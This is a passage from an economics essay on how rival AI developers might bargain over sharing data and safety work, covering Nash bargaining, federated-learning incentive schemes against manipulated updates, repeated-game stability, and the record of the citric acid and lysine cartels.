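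Werner and colleagues chose not to study revenue sharing, but its effect follows from their formulas. If the firms could share revenue, they should pick the plan with the largest total, as in Nash's own case with money. Total revenue falls as the weaker model's quality rises from zero, so it is largest when the weaker firm isn't in the market. The stronger firm, alone with a model of quality 1.0, would charge 0.5, sell to half the customers and earn 0.25.

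Without a deal the firms would earn 0.147 together, so the surplus is 0.103. Splitting it equally gives the stronger firm 0.182 and the weaker firm 0.068. The weaker firm would help the stronger one, close its own business and receive a side payment worth four times its old revenue. Both firms would prefer this to the Nash solution without side payments. Customers would be worse off than if the firms had never shared, with a net benefit of 0.125 instead of 0.212. Such a deal would effectively be a merger, and competition authorities would probably notice it.

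If the weaker firm has to stay in the market and can't make its model worse, the best plan for the pair is the one-way sharing that Werner and colleagues thought unfair, followed by a payment from the stronger firm. Together they would earn 0.204, and an equal split of the surplus would leave the stronger firm with 0.159 and the weaker with 0.045. The weaker firm would earn more than double what it would at the Nash point without payments, but the stronger firm would earn less than the 0.173 it would get there, so it might refuse to discuss payments.

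Being paid in money makes the weaker firm safer in one way, because the firm can ask for payment each round and stop helping if the payments stop. But its model does not improve in either deal.

### When quality includes safety

In Werner and colleagues' example, pooling data would give customers safer cars. If safety is part of quality, the Nash point keeps the weaker firm's product less safe than it could be. The firms could bring both models to a quality of 1.0, but they stop the weaker one at 0.46, and 28% of customers buy it. The stronger firm would know how to fix many of the remaining faults but would have agreed not to help. The paper doesn't raise this, but it again follows from the formulas.

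The stronger model becomes safer, and more than half of all customers use it, so a deal could still be better for safety than no deal. But if the agreement earned the firms money by keeping safety improvements from the weaker model's users, it would undermine its purpose of spreading those improvements.

How far this carries over to frontier developers depends on the kind of safety involved. Business customers will pay for a model that doesn't delete their files or invent legal cases, so a developer that helps a rival prevent such failures gives up part of its advantage. Few customers pay extra for a model that refuses to help someone make a biological weapon, since the harm would mostly fall on other people. A developer that showed a rival how to test for that danger would lose almost no revenue in this market, because neither model's appeal to customers would change much.

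## Rivals who share training data: when the models predict a deal

In the market that Werner and colleagues describe, two firms that share everything earn nothing, because their models differ only in quality. In other formal models, firms can still profit after sharing, for example because they offer different services or because the price is fixed. These formal models predict that rivals of similar size should reach a deal, and they show roughly what its terms would be.

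### How much data the larger firm gives

*Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2023) uses the example of a city with a few taxi companies. Each company collects data on traffic and demand and trains a model to schedule its drivers. More data improves the schedule and lowers costs, but a company that shares its data also lowers its competitors' costs.

The results depend mainly on two numbers. One is the similarity of the products, γ. If two firms sell quantities q₁ and q₂, the first can charge

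p₁ = 1 − q₁ − γq₂

At γ = 0 the rival's sales don't affect the price, and near γ = 1 they lower it almost as much as the firm's own sales do. The other number, β, describes the difficulty of the learning task. A firm with n data points has a cost of a + b/n^β per unit sold, where β is between 0 and 1. A lower β means a harder task, for which additional data stays useful longer.

Tsoy and Konstantinov begin with firms that can share either all their data or none. The smaller firm always wants to share, but the larger one agrees only if its rival has enough data to offer. When β = 1 and the firms compete by choosing how much to sell, the larger firm agrees if it has less than √(2/γ) times its rival's data. At a similarity of γ = 0.8, the limit is 1.58 times. It rises to 2.24 if the similarity is only 0.4, and to 1.71 if the similarity stays at 0.8 but the task is harder, with β = 0.5. If the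 firms compete by setting prices, which is usually fiercer, the limit at a similarity of 0.8 and β = 1 falls to 1.30.

Firms can also share part of their data, and here Tsoy and Konstantinov use the Nash bargaining solution, with no sharing as the disagreement point. They assume that data affects only a small part of costs. Each firm's gain is then proportional to twice the fall in its own unit cost, minus γ times the fall in its rival's. If the larger firm's cost falls by x₁ and the smaller firm's by x₂, the Nash solution maximizes

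(2x₁ − γx₂)(2x₂ − γx₁)

The smaller firm gives all its data, which makes x₁ as large as possible. The product is then largest at x₂ = kx₁, where k = (4 + γ²)/(4γ), and the larger firm releases just enough data to bring x₂ to that level. If β = 1 and the larger firm has r times its rival's data, the fraction it shares is

k / (r(r² + r − k))

At a similarity of 0.8, k is 1.45. If the formula gives a value above 1, the larger firm shares all its data. The table applies the formula to a case where the smaller firm has 100 records and always shares all of them.

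| Larger firm's records | Fraction it shares | Records the smaller firm receives | Would the larger firm accept full sharing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | all | 100 | yes |
| 120 | all | 120 | yes |
| 150 | 42% | 63 | yes |
| 200 | 16% | 32 | no |
| 500 | 1% | 5 | no |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 | no |

In the last row, the smaller firm shares 100 records and receives one, yet it gains 2.5 times as much profit as the larger firm. This is because one extra record is more useful to a firm with 100 records than 100 extra records are to a firm with 1,000. But both gains are tiny, and the smaller firm gets only about 1.5% of the cost reduction it would get from receiving all the larger firm's records.

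Tsoy and Konstantinov don't consider side payments, but their formulas show that money would help a lot. In units where x₁ = 1, a firm with 200 records gains 0.84 and a firm with 100 gains 2.1 if they can exchange only data. If they pooled everything, the larger would lose 1.2 and the smaller would gain 7.2, for a surplus of 6. A side payment of 4.2 from the smaller firm would then leave each with a gain of 3, more than either gets by bartering data. In Werner and colleagues' market, the most profitable use of money was to pay the weaker firm to close, whereas here the smaller firm would pay the larger one to share.

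The Nash solution identifies a good swap, but the deal is not self-enforcing, because each firm would rather receive its rival's data and keep its own. In the same kind of units, two equal firms gain 1.2 each if both share everything. If one takes the other's data and sends nothing, it gains 2 and the other loses 0.8. So each firm gains 0.8 more by withholding, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting, although both do better if neither defects than if both do.

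For three or four firms, Tsoy and Konstantinov simulated a game in which the firm with the most data proposes a coalition first, then the firm with the next most, and so on. They drew 10,000 sets of firms for each setting. The average coalition shrank as products became more similar and as the task became easier, which matches the results for two firms. But the outcome depends on the order of proposals, which isn't fixed among real companies.

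### Raising every firm's profit by the same percentage

Colin-Mourre and colleagues remove prices from the problem. Their firms resemble hotel search sites, which compete on the quality of their recommendations and can't change room prices. A firm with N data points has a model of precision P(N). Customers are more likely to visit a site with a more precise model, and once there, they book with a probability equal to the model's precision. A firm's profit is its market share multiplied by its model's precision.

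In this market, a deal is efficient exactly when at least one firm ends up with all the data. If no firm does, some further exchange would make everyone better off. Many deals are efficient, so Colin-Mourre and colleagues add a fairness condition. They look for contracts that raise every firm's profit by the same percentage, because a firm whose sales rise by 10% might refuse to take part if its competitors' sales double.

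Such a contract raises every firm's precision by the same percentage. The ratio between the firms' market shares then stays the same, so no firm loses customers to another. The most profitable contract of this kind gives all the data to the firm that started with the most, and gives the others just enough to match its percentage gain in precision.

Suppose the precision function is P(x) = x/(x + 100), and the firms start with 300 and 100 data points. Their precisions are 0.75 and 0.5. If customers choose between the two in proportion to precision, the market shares are 60% and 40%, and the profits are 0.45 and 0.2. Giving the larger firm all 400 points raises its precision to 0.8, an increase of 6.7%. The smaller firm's precision must then rise to 0.533, which takes about 14 more points. Both profits rise by 6.7%.

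The table compares this contract with others in the same market.

| Arrangement | Larger firm's data | Smaller firm's data | Larger firm's profit | Smaller firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 300 | 100 | 0.450 | 0.200 |
| Equal percentage gains | 400 | 114 | 0.480 | 0.213 |
| Largest product of gains, without money | 400 | 131 | 0.468 | 0.235 |
| Full sharing, without money | 400 | 400 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
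| Full sharing, with the surplus split equally | 400 | 400 | 0.525 | 0.275 |

If the firms instead chose the single contract with the largest product of gains, which is Nash's rule without lotteries, the smaller firm would receive 31 points rather than 14. Its profit would rise by 17% and the larger firm's by 4%. A dominant firm would therefore have good reason to argue that equal percentage gains are fair. But both firms do best by sharing everything and dividing the gains through a payment between them.

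When the parties divide money, Nash's rule gives each the same gain over what it would earn alone. *Privacy-Preserving Coordinated Operation of Multi-Player Industrial Network Using Secure Aggregation* (2026), for example, uses the rule to divide the savings among industrial plants that coordinate their operations, and every plant gains the same amount. The two developers who earn 10 and 4 alone and 20 together would each gain 3, so they would receive 13 and 7 rather than the 14.3 and 5.7 that equal percentage gains would give them.

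The percentage rule also violates Nash's rescaling axiom. If the smaller developer included 10 of income from an unrelated business in its baseline, the rule would raise its gain from the deal from 5.7 to 7.5, though the deal itself had not changed. The companies could argue for months about which revenues belong in the baseline.

### Why under-reporting doesn't pay

The contract with equal percentage gains can also discourage firms from withholding data. Each firm sends a copy of its data to a trusted central pool, which calculates how much data each should get back. A firm might want to declare less data than it has in order to hold its rivals back. Colin-Mourre and colleagues prove that a firm never gains by doing this, whatever the others declare, as long as each additional data point improves precision by less than the one before.

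In the example, if the smaller firm declared only 50 of its 100 points, it would get back about 3 points instead of 14 and lose almost all of its gain. If the larger firm declared only 200 of its 300, it would still end up with all 400. But the two firms would look closer in size, so the pool would give the smaller one 29 points instead of 14, and the larger firm's profit would fall from 0.48 to 0.47.

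Tying what a firm receives to what it has already handed over removes much of the temptation in Tsoy and Konstantinov's model, where a firm could take everything and send nothing. But the protection covers only the amount of data. If the pool only counted records, a firm could fill its quota with junk and still appear honest.

To test the contract, Colin-Mourre and colleagues used records from Expedia, a hotel-booking site. They trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, to predict which of 100 groups of hotels a customer would book. A prediction succeeded if the right group was among the model's top one, three or five guesses. They then divided 20,000 records among two to ten imaginary firms.

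Profits rose by 8% to 68%. The smallest gain came with two very unequal firms and an easy task, and the largest with several similar firms and the hardest task. Gains also rose with the number of firms, but only because a fixed amount of data was divided into smaller and more equal pieces. The measured precision curves didn't quite satisfy the theorem's condition, yet a firm that under-reported alone gained at most 0.038%. When two firms misreported, the largest gain was 1.4%.

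The predictions in this test are real, but the firms are imaginary and their profits come from the market-share formula. The firms also all hold random samples of the same company's records. Actual rivals might hold quite different data, which could make sharing more valuable and would certainly make it harder to measure each firm's contribution.

### Why similar firms can make a deal here

Both models predict that deals are more likely between firms with similar amounts of data, because data has diminishing returns. A firm with far more data than its rival learns little from a swap but helps the rival a lot, while two similar firms help each other about equally.

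That reasoning does not apply to Werner and colleagues' firms, because equal quality destroys their revenue. Nothing else sets the firms apart, and they can undercut each other. In Tsoy and Konstantinov's model, by contrast, two taxi companies with equally good schedules still differ in their cars and the districts they serve, so data lowers their costs without making their services more alike. In Colin-Mourre and colleagues' model, equally precise sites split the customers, and neither can undercut the other because the hotels set the prices.

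Firms in Tsoy and Konstantinov's model can therefore compete on price and still share data, but the range of acceptable partners narrows as their products become more alike. With β = 1, the larger firm can have up to 1.30 times its rival's data at a similarity of 0.8, but only 1.07 times at 0.95 and 1.015 times at 0.99. As the similarity approaches 1, full sharing becomes unprofitable for any firm with slightly more data than its rival, and the gains of exactly equal firms approach zero.

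The leading AI developers' models are close in quality, so much depends on what else keeps their customers. If businesses stay with a developer because of its software tools, contracts or strengths in certain tasks, these economic models suggest that developers could share a lot and still earn money. If customers switch whenever another model is a little better or cheaper, Werner and colleagues' prediction is closer to the truth. The lasting price differences that Demirer and colleagues found between models of similar intelligence support the more hopeful view, but they don't show whether the similarity is closer to 0.8 or 0.95.

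Both of the models that predict a deal also assume that firms know how much data their rivals have, that all the data is of the same kind, and that everyone sends it honestly. Competitors do train models together, as ten drug companies did in one project, but without the assumption of honesty, a coalition can lose all its members in two ways.

### Updates that damage a rival's model

Dorner and colleagues study firms that gain when their own model improves and also when their rivals' models get worse. In the simplest version, each firm has some measurements and wants to estimate an average. It sends its estimate to a server, which returns the mean of all the estimates.

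A firm can add random noise to the message it sends the server. Because the firm knows what noise it added, it can subtract the noise's effect from the server's answer, so the noise harms only the other firms. As long as the others give any weight to the server's answer, more noise is better for the sender. The game therefore has no equilibrium in which every firm limits its noise, and pooling becomes useless.

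Dorner and colleagues' remedy is to charge each firm in proportion to the squared distance between its message and the average message. The other firms share the money equally. If everyone is honest, the expected payments cancel out. With N firms, honesty is an equilibrium once the charge per unit exceeds

1 / ((N − 1)² − 1)

This is 1/3 for three firms and 1/80 for ten. For two firms, the formula requires dividing by zero, because two messages are always equally far from their average. Each firm's charge therefore equals its refund, however much either lies, so the scheme can't deter lying between just two developers.

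The same idea extends to training a model over many rounds. Under stronger assumptions, Dorner and colleagues prove that large enough charges can make the noise as small as one likes, again only with more than two firms. They tested this on a set of handwritten characters and a set of Twitter messages, treating each writer as a participant and letting a third of the writers add noise. Those writers benefited from adding noise when there were no charges, but with high enough charges their best choice was to add almost none. Most of the honest writers paid very little, even though their handwriting and language differed.

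The scheme treats any unusual message as suspicious. The theory deals with this by assuming that the firms' differences are random draws from one common source, so no firm expects to stand out more than another. But a developer with distinctive safety data, say from a field its rivals don't serve, would send unusual updates and be penalized round after round, even though it might be the most valuable partner.

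Dorner and colleagues also designed a version without money, in which the server sends noisier answers to firms whose messages look suspicious. Early versions of the paper overstated what this could do. They found a missing assumption while using a language model to help formalize the results in Lean, a proof-checking language. A firm that completely ignored the server's answer would not be hurt by a noisier one, so it could send unlimited noise to hurt the others. The corrected theorem requires every firm to rely on the shared estimate at least a little, because the threat of losing accurate answers deters only firms that use them.

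### When firms can't see the quality of each other's data

Collaboration can fail even when the participants don't compete. In *Unravelling in Collaborative Learning*, Capitaine, Boursier and colleagues (2024) studied participants who each want an accurate model but also want to keep their data collection costs low. Their data varies in how well it represents the task, and only the owner knows how good its data is.

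If the quality of each participant's data were public, a well-meaning coordinator would admit everyone but collect data only from those whose data is best. Among these contributors, it would ask for less from those with better data, because they could do well alone and would leave if it asked for too much.

When quality is hidden, this generosity backfires. Anyone who claims to have excellent data is asked for less, so every contributor says so. The coordinator then can't ask less of the participants who really have good data, and they do better by training alone. Their departure lowers the average quality, which gives the next best a reason to leave. Capitaine and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium where participants don't randomize, the coalition is either empty or contains only the participant with the worst data. The economist George Akerlof described the same process in the used-car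 market in 1970, where buyers who couldn't recognize good cars paid too little to keep them on sale.

Payments can solve this. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, each participant pays or receives an amount based on its effect on everyone else, which makes honesty its best choice. But Capitaine and colleagues show that at least one participant would have to receive money, so a coordinator that can only offer better or worse models can't use the mechanism.

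Their alternative is for the coordinator to inspect the data itself. It takes a small sample from each participant, compares it with a few trusted examples of the task, and uses its own estimate of quality to decide how much more data to request, so it no longer relies on what participants say about their data. Full participation is then an equilibrium with high probability, but other equilibria may exist, and a group of participants might still do better by leaving together.

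Inspection seems the more promising remedy for AI developers because they already test models and data. But the coordinator needs trusted examples, which may be scarce for a rare danger such as help with biological weapons. The proof also assumes that the sample is representative, but a competitor could send good data for inspection and worse data afterwards.

### Paying competitors to contribute

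Several recent schemes use money to keep organizations in pooled training. Nguyen, Van Huynh and Pham (2026), in *Cooperate to Compete*, consider competing organizations, such as private hospitals, that can improve a shared model by generating synthetic data. An organization that generates more also helps its competitors. To make up for this, those that contribute less pay those that contribute more. For each pair, the payment is

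compensation rate × intensity of competition × gap in contributions

where the gap is the difference between the two organizations' training losses. One side's payment is the other's income, so the scheme needs no outside money. The compensation rate can't exceed what any organization earns from a given gap, because an organization that had to pay more than it gained would leave. As an example, Nguyen and colleagues mention a Spanish law of 2014 that made news aggregators pay publishers, after which Google closed its news service in Spain.

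They simulated ten organizations on three image-recognition tasks. At a moderate level of competition, raising the compensation rate from 10 to 200 increased the amount of synthetic data by 107%, 91% and 33%. At a rate of 90, the payments recovered about 28% to 35% of the total benefit lost to competition. A rate of 200, which the cap still allowed, recovered much more, bringing the organizations' combined gain from generating data to 81%, 84% and 94% of what it would have been without competition.

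*A Coopetitive-Compatible Data Generation Framework for Cross-silo Federated Learning* (Nguyen and Pham, 2025), which presents an earlier version of the scheme, concluded that organizations generate more synthetic data when competition is stronger. The 2026 version measures contributions and competitive losses differently, and finds that they generate less. This reversal is a reason not to rely heavily on either set of figures.

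The scheme also has two gaps that matter for rivals. First, Nguyen and colleagues count participation as rational if an organization's net benefit is at least zero. Nash's disagreement point is a stricter test, because the organization must do at least as well as it would by training alone. Second, the payments depend on losses that a formula predicts from each organization's amount of data, so an organization that exaggerated how much it had generated would get paid for the exaggeration unless somebody checked.

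*Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) proposes paying each participant for what it contributes, which makes honesty the best choice whatever the others do. The paper shows that, in a qualified sense, no other scheme achieves this in its setting. But the payments don't balance, so someone outside the group has to fund them. Dorner and colleagues' payments do balance in expectation, but they guarantee that honesty is best only when the others are honest too.

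*Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents* (2026) offers balanced payments without a central server and proves that a participant's incentive to manipulate its updates shrinks to zero as training continues. Under earlier schemes for federated learning, the total gain from manipulation could grow without limit.

With more than two firms, a group might also leave and train together. *Toward a Sustainable Federated Learning Ecosystem* (2026) applies the least core, a rule from cooperative game theory, to this problem. Ideally, no group of companies could earn more by leaving than its members receive by staying. That may be impossible, so the least core makes the largest gain any group could get by leaving as small as possible. Nash's rule compares only the full deal with no deal, so it does not protect against two of three developers leaving the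 third behind.

### Splitting revenue with a firm that adapts the model

A bargained revenue split is easier to arrange when the firms do different jobs. *Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) models a generalist, which builds a general-purpose model, and a specialist, which adapts it for a particular use. The two firms first agree on the generalist's share of revenue, δ. The generalist then invests in the model, and the specialist then decides how much to improve it. In one example, the generalist's share is 80%. The generalist brings the model's performance to 21, and the specialist raises it to 25. Revenue is also 25, of which the generalist gets 20 and the specialist gets 5.

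The revenue split affects how much each firm invests, so it changes the size of the surplus as well as its division. Suppose each firm's costs rise with the square of the improvement it makes, and the specialist's costs are a quarter of the generalist's for the same improvement. A generalist with all the bargaining power would then take only 57% of the revenue, because a larger share would leave the specialist too little reason to invest. Nash's rule gives the generalist about 31%.

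When the two firms' costs are equal, Nash's rule divides the revenue equally. But a single company that owned both businesses would earn a third more than the two firms together, because each firm bears the full cost of its own effort and receives only half the revenue from it. Developers who split revenue from pooled safety work would face the same problem, so a clause that divides the money well can still weaken their incentive to do the work.

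Laufer and colleagues find that when one general model serves many specialists, some specialists contribute, some sell the model without improving it, and others stay out. The generalist can still profit from the second group's sales, and it can tolerate their free-riding because the specialists are its customers, not its competitors. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) also models firms that adapt a general model, but the model's maker sets prices for fine-tuning and use instead of bargaining over revenue, and two competing firms decide how much to buy.

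Laufer and colleagues assume that the firms keep to the share they first agreed. But the generalist has spent its money on the model by the time the specialist starts work, so the specialist could reopen the talks and demand a larger share. A generalist that expected this would invest less from the start.

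## Cartels: dividing a gain with no court to enforce it

A cartel is a group of competitors who agree to fix prices or divide up a market. Most countries forbid cartels, so no member can sue another for breaking the agreement, and only self-interest keeps the members to their shares. Prosecutors have published the meeting notes, sales figures and secret recordings of many cartels, which makes cartels the best-documented test of whether rivals will keep to a division without a contract. AI developers might be able to sign a contract, if competition law let them, but a court would struggle to tell whether a firm had sent its partner its best data or its second best, so on points like that they would be in much the same position as a cartel.

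### When a repeated deal holds

The two developers earn 10 and 4 alone and 20 together, and Nash's rule gives them 13 and 7. Suppose they repeat the exchange every period. By defecting, the first developer would earn 16 for one period, or the second would earn 14. The other developer then stops sharing for good, and they go back to earning 10 and 4.

Let s be a firm's payoff from sharing, D its payoff from defecting, d its payoff without a deal, and δ its discount factor. Sharing forever is worth

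s + δs + δ²s + … = s / (1 − δ)

Defecting is worth D now and d in every later period, which comes to

D + δd / (1 − δ)

Multiplying both by 1 − δ shows that sharing is at least as good when s ≥ (1 − δ)D + δd, or

δ ≥ (D − s) / (D − d)

The first firm therefore needs a discount factor of at least (16 − 13)/(16 − 10) = 0.5, and the second needs at least (14 − 7)/(14 − 4) = 0.7. If both have a discount factor of 0.65, the second firm will defect, so the Nash split fails.

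Other splits of the same 20 would also hold. At a discount factor of 0.65, the first firm needs at least 12.1 to keep to the agreement and the second needs at least 7.5. These minimums add up to 19.6, just under the 20 available, so a split of 12.3 and 7.7 holds. The table shows the lowest discount factor at which each firm keeps to various splits.

| Split | First firm needs | Second firm needs | The deal holds from |
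|---|---|---|---|
| 14.3 and 5.7 (equal percentage gains) | 0.29 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 13 and 7 (Nash) | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 12.3 and 7.7 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 12.25 and 7.75 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| 12 and 8 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 10 and 10 (equal payoffs) | 1 | 0.40 | never |

The Nash split fails at 0.65 because Nash's rule does not depend on the firms' payoffs from cheating, 16 and 14. If the second firm's payoff from cheating rose from 14 to 40, the rule would still give that firm 7.

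This matters less when the firms are patient. At a discount factor of 0.9, any split that gives the first firm between 10.6 and 15 will hold, and 13 is within that range. Fudenberg and Maskin recount that James Friedman proved a general version of this in 1971: sufficiently patient players can sustain any outcome that leaves all of them better off than their one-shot equilibrium. The parties still need a way to choose among the many splits that patience makes possible, and Nash's rule could provide one.

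A period here is the time a partner takes to notice the cheating and stop sharing. If that is a year, a discount factor of 0.7 also looks very low for a company, because it is equivalent to an interest rate of 43%. If noticing takes twice as long, the defector collects D twice, and δ² has to meet the condition instead of δ. At δ = 0.8, the Nash split holds if the partner notices after one period but fails if it takes two, because 0.8² is only 0.64.

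The threat to stop sharing forever is also hard to believe. After a breach, the firms together lose 6 in every period they don't share, so both would be tempted to resume. At a discount factor of 0.8, the second firm gains by cheating unless its partner then refuses to share for at least four periods.

### Dividing by temptation

Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, proposed a rule that does take account of what each party could gain by cheating. Under "balanced temptation", the parties adjust their shares until the same discount factor is the breaking point for all of them. For the two developers that means solving

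(16 − s) / 6 = (14 − (20 − s)) / 10

which gives the first firm 12.25 and the second 7.75. Both firms then need a discount factor of 0.625, and no other split holds at a lower one. Friedman published a correction in 1973 because one of the paper's propositions is not true in general. The developers' case is simple enough to escape such trouble. A firm's breaking point falls steadily as its share rises, so the two breaking points are equal at exactly one split.

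*Managerial Collusive Behavior under Asymmetric Incentive Schemes* (Guigou and de Lamirande, 2015) applies the rule to managers whose pay falls when a rival's profit rises. Two managers who care only about their own firm's profit can share a monopoly if their discount factors are at least 0.53. The minimum rises to 0.61, by the paper's formulas, if each manager counts a dollar of the rival's profit as 50 cents lost. If only one manager does this, balanced temptation gives that manager's firm 60% of the market. AI developers who care about being ahead as well as about profit would likewise be harder to hold to a deal and would need a bigger share to stay in it.

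Balanced temptation therefore favors the party with more to gain from cheating. If the second developer could earn 16 by defecting instead of 14, its balanced share would rise from 7.75 to 8, and the lowest discount factor at which the agreement holds would rise from 0.625 to 0.67. Friedman's rule thus lets a firm profit by becoming less trustworthy, which seems at least as bad as Nash's rule letting it profit by damaging its partner's prospects if no deal is reached.

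One compromise keeps Nash's rule but applies it only to deals the parties would carry out. Harrington, Hobbs and colleagues (2005), in *Collusive game solutions via optimization*, applied this to firms that collude over how much to produce. They pointed out that earlier work had let the firms bargain over every feasible outcome, including ones they did not intend to carry out.

For the developers at a discount factor of 0.65, this version of Nash's rule gives 12.5 and 7.5, the self-enforcing split closest to 13 and 7. It leaves the second firm exactly indifferent between sharing and cheating, so the deal would collapse if the discount factor fell to 0.64. The balanced split would still hold at 0.64. Developers unsure of their partner's patience would probably do better to accept a slightly lower Nash product in return for some room for error.

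### The last round

Everything so far assumes that there is always a next period. If both firms know that the tenth exchange will be the last, neither has any reason to share in the tenth, because the partner can't punish it afterwards. Both will therefore defect in the tenth whatever happened in the ninth, so they have no reason to share in the ninth either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier exchange. *Reputation and Repeated Games*, a textbook chapter, applies this reasoning to a chain store that could fight off new competitors in one market after another. Everyone knows that the store won't fight in the last market, so it can't build a reputation by fighting in earlier ones and has no reason to fight in any of them.

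An uncertain ending is less destructive. As Harrington and colleagues note, the number of periods doesn't have to be infinite as long as the firms always see some chance of another. But if each period has a probability q of being the last, a firm must multiply its discount factor by 1 − q. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a 30% chance of ending, the effective discount factor is 0.63. The Nash split then fails, and the deal holds only if the first firm's share is between 12.22 and 12.3. If the chance of ending is one in three, the effective factor is 0.6. No split works in that case, because the firms would need at least 12.4 and 8 to keep to the deal and have only 20 to divide.

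Growth, by contrast, makes a split easier to sustain. If every payoff in the example grew by 20% a period, the effective factor of 0.6 would rise to 0.72, and even the Nash split would hold. AI developers are growing fast, but there is also a real chance that their sharing will end abruptly. One of them might go bankrupt, be bought, or come to expect its next model to be so far ahead that it will never need its partner again. A developer in any of these positions would treat the current exchange as the last, perhaps before its partner knew anything had changed.

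### Quotas, scoresheets and buy-backs

In March 1991, four producers of citric acid, which is used in soft drinks and detergents, met in Basel. The price of citric acid in Europe had fallen by around 45% in five years. The European Commission's 2001 decision against the producers describes their arrangement in unusual detail.

The members based each firm's quota on its average sales from 1988 to 1990. Under the final quotas, Haarmann & Reimer got 32% of combined sales, the American company ADM 26.3%, Jungbunzlauer 23% and Hoffmann-La Roche 13.7%. The members set aside the other 5% for a fifth producer, Cerestar Bioproducts, apparently before Cerestar knew that the cartel existed.

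Every member reported its sales to a secretary in Basel by the seventh of each month, and the secretary telephoned the figures back to the others. Nobody audited the numbers, but members could compare them with totals from their trade association, and that comparison would have exposed a large lie. A member that sold more than its quota in one year had to buy citric acid the next year from members that had sold less.

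Past sales are a convenient basis for quotas because they are hard to dispute. When all members get the same price rise, such quotas give roughly equal percentage gains rather than the equal absolute gains of Nash's rule. They also don't account for how much each member could gain by cheating. Jungbunzlauer had nearly tripled its capacity between 1985 and 1990, so a quota based on average past sales probably left it with a lot of spare capacity, and the others later accused it of undercutting them. The Commission doesn't connect the two. Under Friedman's rule, the firm with the most room to cheat would have had a bigger quota.

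The buy-back rule soon faced a test. By the end of 1991, Haarmann & Reimer had oversold and owed ADM a purchase of 7,000 tonnes, which it was reluctant to make. At a meeting in Jerusalem in May 1992, the chairman, from Hoffmann-La Roche, warned that refusing would destroy the trust on which the cartel depended. Haarmann & Reimer eventually bought about 7,200 tonnes. No court could have made it pay, so the payment itself had to be self-enforcing. A firm will pay a bill of this kind only if the bill is no larger than the value of staying in the deal,

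(s − d) / (1 − δ)

The second developer gains 3 per period under the Nash split, so at a discount factor of 0.8 it would give up as much as 15 to keep its place.

A cartel in lysine, an additive for animal feed, worked similarly. ADM was also a member of this cartel, and an ADM executive working as an informant helped the FBI record its meetings. *The Fly On The Wall Has Been Bugged* (Hammond, 2001), a speech by the US Justice Department's director of criminal antitrust enforcement, describes a monthly scoresheet that compared each firm's sales with its allocation. Firms adjusted their sales when they drifted from their allocations. At the end of the year, firms that had sold too much bought the excess amount from firms that had sold too little. This reduced the incentive to sell extra, and so the incentive to cut prices.

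Agreeing on the quotas was much harder than running them. ADM entered the lysine market in 1991 with a plant that roughly doubled the world's capacity. According to the European Commission's decision of 2000, ADM let its competitors inspect the plant and began selling at low prices to convince them that it was serious and that refusing a deal would be costly. These moves resemble the opening threats in Nash's 1953 game. ADM's proposed allocation was 48,000 tonnes in June 1992. The main producers settled in December 1993, and ADM got 67,000 tonnes for 1994 plus a share of the market's growth. Prices rose and then fell back during those 18 months, and the producers blamed the fall on their failure to agree on volumes.

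The Korean producer Sewon would accept 34,000 tonnes instead of 37,000 only if independent accountants checked its rivals' 1992 sales, but the others insisted on using their own accountants. When Sewon went over the lower figure, the Japanese company Ajinomoto told it to buy the excess from the other members, and ADM threatened to put pressure on prices. These firms were already breaking the law together, yet they wouldn't let an outsider look at their books. Developers would presumably be at least as reluctant to open their training data to an inspector a rival had chosen.

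Harrington (2006), in *How Do Cartels Operate?*, compared about 20 European Commission decisions and found that cartels monitored sales more than prices and often used buy-backs as compensation. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007), in *Collusion under monitoring of sales*, offered a possible explanation. They modeled firms that can see each other's sales but not each other's prices, as in the lysine and vitamins cartels. Such a firm can't be sure whether a rival cheated or was lucky. For the class of markets they studied, punishments that fall on all firms alike can't sustain any collusion, but payments from over-sellers to under-sellers can. These payments also keep the money within the group, while a price war cuts profits even for firms that complied.

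### How long cartels last and why they end

*What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) surveyed the evidence and found that cartels lasted about five years on average. Many collapsed within a year, but many others lasted five to ten years and some lasted for decades. Following George Stigler's work in the 1960s, many economists had expected cartels to collapse quickly because every member gains by secretly undercutting the others. Cheating did end some cartels, but the most frequent causes of failure were new competitors and disputes over the terms of the deal.

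*Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2010) covers 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. The cartels lasted 8.1 years on average, with a median of 7. The table groups the causes of breakup.

| Main cause of breakup | Cartels | Average life in years |
|---|---|---|
| Antitrust investigation | 49 | 7.8 |
| A member confessed in return for amnesty | 17 | 10.3 |
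| Growing competition from outsiders | 7 | 6.4 |
| Cheating | 6 | 7.7 |
| Unknown | 2 | 4.5 |

Cheating looks rare in this table, but a member that confesses is also defecting, and Levenstein and Suslow treat confession as a choice that depends on what the cartel is still worth to the member. The French company Rhône-Poulenc told the authorities about a cartel in methionine, another feed additive, which no longer had much effect on prices because a large producer stayed outside it. It did not report a cartel in methylglucamine, where the two members controlled the whole world market. The condition for a repeated deal would predict this, because the company had more to lose from ending the profitable cartel. Cheating and confession together ended 23 of the 79 cartels for which the cause of the breakup is known.

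Levenstein and Suslow then estimated what made a cartel more likely to end without an outside investigation. In a given year, cartels with a compensation scheme ended this way at about one-seventh the rate of those without one. Cartels that had retaliated against cheats ended at about four times the rate of those that had not. Nearly all the cartels threatened retaliation, but only 19% ever carried it out, and those that did were often fighting over what the terms should be. Cartels with a member that could not cover its interest payments broke up at more than three times the usual rate, whereas changes in the market interest rate had no detectable effect. Ordinary impatience seems to matter much less than having a partner that may not survive long enough to benefit from keeping to the agreement.

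The number of members made no detectable difference, although in simple theory it should. If n equal firms share a monopoly profit, and any one of them could take all of it for one period before competition wiped out their profits, each needs a discount factor of at least 1 − 1/n to keep cooperating, which is 0.5 for two firms and 0.75 for four. Industries with too many firms may never form a cartel, which would hide the effect.

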